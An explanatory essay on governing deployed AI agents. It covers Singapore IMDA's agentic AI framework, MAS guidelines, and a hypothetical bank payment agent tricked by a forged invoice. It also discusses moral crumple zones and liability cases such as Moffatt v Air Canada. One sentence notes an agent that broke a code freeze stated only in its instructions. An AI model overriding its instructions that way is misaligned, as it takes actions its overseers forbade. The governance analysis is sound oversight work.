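The EU AI Act and SB 53 place duties on companies but mostly let each company decide which of its people will carry them out. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, has published guidance on that decision. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is meant for any organisation that runs agents, whether it builds or buys them. The first version appeared in January. The current version, 1.5, was published in May and updated in June, and it takes account of comments from more than 60 companies.

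The framework is voluntary. Conventus Law points out that organisations are still legally accountable for what their agents do. That accountability comes from other laws, whereas the EU's duties will themselves be binding. In October a minister told Singapore's Parliament that existing rules already apply to agents and that the government was reviewing how to strengthen them (Tan, 2026, *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*).

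### The four parts

IMDA divides the work into limiting risks before launch, making people accountable, applying technical controls, and helping users to use agents responsibly.

IMDA's most concrete advice is about limits. It distinguishes an agent's action-space (what its tools and permissions allow it to do) from its autonomy (how far it decides for itself how to reach a goal). An agent that can read invoices but not pay them has a small action-space, even if it decides for itself how to read them. IMDA prefers limits built into the system to limits written in the agent's instructions. Lemkin's code freeze existed only as text, which did not stop the agent from breaking it.

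The software company Dayos, one of the framework's case studies, sorts requests to its IT department by how much harm a mistake would do, whether the mistake could be undone, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles about 60 per cent of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. Another 30 per cent need an engineer's approval, and the agent does not handle the remaining 10 per cent, which include security changes. This is a sensible way to decide where people are needed, but Dayos wrote the account itself and gives no error rates.

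IMDA recommends giving each agent its own identity, listing it in a central register and linking it to a human user, a department or a supervising agent. A person should not be able to give an agent more access than that person has. Since the link can be to a department or another agent, the framework doesn't strictly require a named person for every agent. PwC's case study comes closer to doing so, with a "use case owner" who is accountable for whether a report-writing agent suits its purpose and has proper human oversight. AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026) reports that the government is also building an internal register of the agents that public agencies use and the officers responsible for them.

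After launch, an organisation should introduce the agent gradually, keep logs that nobody can delete, and decide in advance which events trigger an alert and how to respond. A minor alert can wait for a scheduled review, while a serious one may require halting the agent until a person has looked at it. Users should learn at the start that they are dealing with an agent, what it can do and how it uses their data. They should also have a human contact in case the agent malfunctions or they disagree with a decision.

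### A bank's agent pays a false invoice

In this invented case, a bank in Singapore offers small businesses an agent that reads their invoices and pays them. The bank bought the agent from a vendor, which runs it on a model rented from another company. Ravi, a restaurant owner, signs up. A criminal breaks into his fish supplier's email account and sends a copy of a real invoice for S$18,400, with a note that the supplier has changed banks. The agent finds that the name and amount match Ravi's orders and pays the criminal.

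The table applies the framework's general advice to this case.

| Party | Before launch | When an alert comes | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Tells the vendor about known weaknesses | Answers urgent questions from the vendor | Keeps the same model available for a rerun |
| Agent vendor | Builds the limits, the log and a way to stop the agent | Helps the bank read the trace | Corrects the fault and warns other customers |
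| Bank | Decides what the agent may pay alone, and appoints and trains staff | Tries to recover the money and tells Ravi | Investigates and decides on compensation |
| Supervising employee | Checks that the alerts and the stop work | Decides whether to stop the agent | Explains what she saw and did |
| Customer | Sets his own approval limit | Confirms or disputes the invoice | Reports the fraud and can challenge the bank's decision |

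IMDA addresses its advice to the organisation that runs the agent, so the first two rows depend largely on what the bank can negotiate in its contracts. A small bank may have little influence over a large model developer. IMDA suggests asking the vendor for features such as logs of tool calls, and giving the agent less to do if the vendor can't provide them.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank, issued guidelines on AI risk on 7 October 2026, which take effect a year later (Xinhua, *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions*, 2026). The guidelines cover agents (Digital Policy Alert, *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*) and make banks accountable for AI that other companies supply (CNA, *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines*, 2026). Breaching MAS guidelines is not in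 itself an offence, but MAS can count a breach against a bank when it assesses the bank's risks. MAS intends to consult the industry in 2027 on whether agents need further guidance (Tan, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*, 2026).

### From the alert to a decision

Three minutes after the payment, the bank's monitoring software detects that S$18,400 has gone to an account Ravi has never paid before. IMDA recommends planning the response in advance but leaves much of the plan to the bank.

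| Question | A workable answer | What the framework provides |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the alert? | Hui Min, the employee on duty, or a deputy if she doesn't respond within five minutes | Escalation to a human supervisor, and a default of refusing actions when nobody is reachable |
| Who may stop the agent? | Hui Min, without asking anyone, though restarting it needs the risk department's agreement | A halt for serious alerts, but no rule on who orders it or who ends it |
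| Who tells those affected? | The customer service team, which phones Ravi and the real supplier the same day | A contact whom users can approach, but no duty to notify anyone |
| Who reviews the cause? | Risk staff who do not run the agent, with the vendor's help | Permanent logs, but nothing on the reviewer's independence |

The third row has the most serious gap. As a user, Ravi at least has a number to call. His supplier is owed S$18,400 but never used the agent, so the framework's advice on users does not cover the supplier. The framework also doesn't set a deadline for answering a complaint or specify who bears the loss.

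Hui Min stops the agent and asks the receiving bank to freeze the money, but this may be too late because instant transfers take seconds. The bank's earlier decision to require approval only for payments above S$20,000 mattered more. IMDA lists payments among the irreversible actions that may need a person's approval, but the tests on Claude Code users suggest that people who approve everything soon stop reading. The bank would do better to hold every first payment to a new account, whatever the amount, until somebody has phoned the supplier on a number already on file.

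A case study in the framework shows how a company can enforce such a limit. At Terminal 3, a data privacy company, the head of human resources sets a ceiling for the payroll agent's bank transfer before each monthly run, and secure hardware blocks anything outside the limits. A similar control that used a list of approved accounts would have stopped the payment to the criminal. A spending ceiling alone would have stopped it only if the ceiling was below S$18,400.

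Working with companies, MAS has also published a white paper on safeguards for financial agents. It covers how to authorise an agent's actions, when to involve a person and what to record at each decision (Rahmat Lim, *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance*). In November, MAS announced plans for a protocol to establish an agent's identity, authority and mandate (Tan, 2026, *MAS lays groundwork for AI agents to make payments, manage funds*). Identity checks would not have prevented this fraud, because the agent was genuine and Ravi had authorised it to pay his suppliers. The supplier's account number was false, and the bank needs to test for that before launch by sending the agent forged invoices. In October, IMDA released a kit for testing the tools agents use, the data they access and the decisions they make (Chee, 2026, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help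 firms test AI agents*).

In its 2026 report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sorts monitoring into six kinds (functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts) and lists the unsolved problems in each. The false invoice involves at least three of these kinds, since the agent misjudged a document, a criminal exploited it and the bank's approval rule kept people out of the decision. Different departments could easily each see only one part. NIST is more candid about how immature the methods are, while IMDA's framework is more useful to a bank that must soon decide who will receive the alerts.

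### The named owner and the moral crumple zone

Suppose the bank responds to the fraud by naming Hui Min as the agent's owner and requiring her to approve every payment above S$5,000. There are about 600 of these a day, which gives her 48 seconds for each if she works eight hours without a break. Her screen shows the supplier's name, the amount and the words "matches previous orders", but it does not show when an account number has changed. When another false invoice arrives, for S$9,000, she approves it, and the bank blames human error in its report.

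The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her 2019 paper *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish argues that a person in an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the system and its makers, even though that person had little control. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A control room light showed that a valve had received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed, but it was stuck open. Hui Min's "matches previous orders" is misleading in much the same way.

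IMDA recognizes part of this problem, warning that people tend to trust a system that has worked well before. It recommends short, clear approval requests and reviewers who know the subject. It also suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. These figures could protect Hui Min, because an average of 48 seconds per payment would show that the bank had given her an impossible job. But they could also be used against her, because IMDA suggests looking for "outlier" reviewers whose decisions differ from their colleagues', and a manager could attribute a low rejection rate to her carelessness. The bank should therefore check her workload and screen before judging her.

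Organisations still have good reasons to name an owner. If a whole department is responsible, each person can assume that somebody else is checking the agent, and Ravi's complaint may be passed from person to person. A named owner with enough seniority can also insist on changes before anything goes wrong. PwC's arrangement works better than the bank's in this respect, because its owner answers for whether the agent is suitable and the oversight adequate, while other people review each report. Hui Min is called the owner but does the job of a reviewer. The owner should be the manager who decides how the agent operates, and Hui Min should answer only for the alerts she could realistically assess.

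For the assignment to be fair, the owner needs:

- Authority to stop the agent at once, refuse to restart it, lower its limits and block a launch. An owner who needs a sales director's permission to stop the agent can't fairly answer for the delay.
- Time to do the work. If the bank held only payments to new accounts, and there were 40 of these a day, a reviewer would have 12 minutes for each, enough to phone the supplier. The owner must be able to get more staff or reduce the agent's work when the number rises.
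- Information about the particular action and about the agent. Tencent's coding agent explains complex commands in plain language before asking for approval. The bank's equivalent would be "This pays S$18,400 to an account you have never used for this supplier." The owner also needs to hear about model changes, known faults and earlier near misses.

Afterwards, the bank could apply accident investigators' substitution test by showing several other trained employees the same screen and giving them the same 48 seconds. If most of them also approve the payment, replacing Hui Min would not solve the problem. To run this test, the bank has to record what her screen showed as well as which button she pressed.

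None of this should affect Ravi's claim. Naming an owner determines who inside the bank has to explain the failure, but Ravi dealt with the bank, so he should not have to prove which employee or supplier made the mistake.

### What *Moffatt v. Air Canada* settles

In Jake Moffatt's dispute with Air Canada over a bereavement fare, the Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected what it saw as an attempt to treat the airline's chatbot as "a separate legal entity", according to Law360's *Court rejects Air Canada's remarkable denial of liability regarding misinformation*. The tribunal found that Air Canada owed a duty of care to people who used the chatbot and had not taken reasonable care to make its answers accurate (Thompson (2024), *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*). This was negligent misrepresentation, and $650.88 of the total award was for damages.

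Air Canada's other arguments also failed. Customers do not have to check one part of a company's website against another, as Business Law Today explains, so it did not help the airline that the correct policy was one click away. The airline also relied on the terms of its contract with Moffatt but did not provide them.

The ruling clearly rejects the argument that a company is not responsible for what its chatbot says, but it carries limited legal weight. The Civil Resolution Tribunal is not a court, and its decisions do not bind other judges. The legal scholar Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it "a low-level decision" that analysed the problem rather superficially.

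*Moffatt* would give Ravi only limited help. The bank could hardly argue that its agent was a separate being responsible for its own payments. But Moffatt won because he relied on a false statement, and the payment agent told Ravi nothing. Ravi would probably have to argue that the payment went beyond what he had authorised, or that the bank had failed to take reasonable care. The bank might reply that he had authorised it to pay invoices and that the criminal had deceived them both. *Moffatt* does not settle how much care an agent's operator must take, or how to divide a loss between a bank, a vendor and a model developer. It also gives little help to the fish supplier, who did not rely on anything the agent wrote.

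### Cases about software that acts

*Quoine v B2C2*, an earlier Singapore case decided on appeal in 2020, deals more directly with automated actions. A fault on a cryptocurrency exchange led a customer's trading program to sell at about 250 times the market price. The exchange cancelled the trades, arguing among other things that the contracts rested on a mistake. The court looked at what the program's author knew to decide whether the customer had known of the mistake, because the program had done exactly what he wrote it to do. That reasoning is much harder to apply to Ravi's agent, because nobody wrote a rule telling it to accept a changed account number.

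A later American case, *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), goes further than *Moffatt* on who can be liable. A rejected job applicant sued Workday, whose software screened applications for employers. A federal court in California allowed part of the claim to proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' legal agent. By the same reasoning, a vendor might have to answer for work its software does on a customer's behalf. But the court decided only whether the claim could proceed, and the claim fell under discrimination law, which has its own definition of an employer's agent.

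No Australian court has yet tested liability for what AI agents do, according to Mallesons' *Governance in the age of agentic AI*. The law firm expects courts there to treat an agent as part of a company's IT systems, which could make its actions harder for the company to disown than those of an employee who exceeds their authority. No court anywhere appears to have issued a final judgment yet on who pays when an agent based on a language model makes a harmful transaction that nobody specifically ordered. California's lawsuit against OpenAI concerns agents that acted without such an order, so it could extend the law beyond *Moffatt*, although it involves a break-in rather than a payment.
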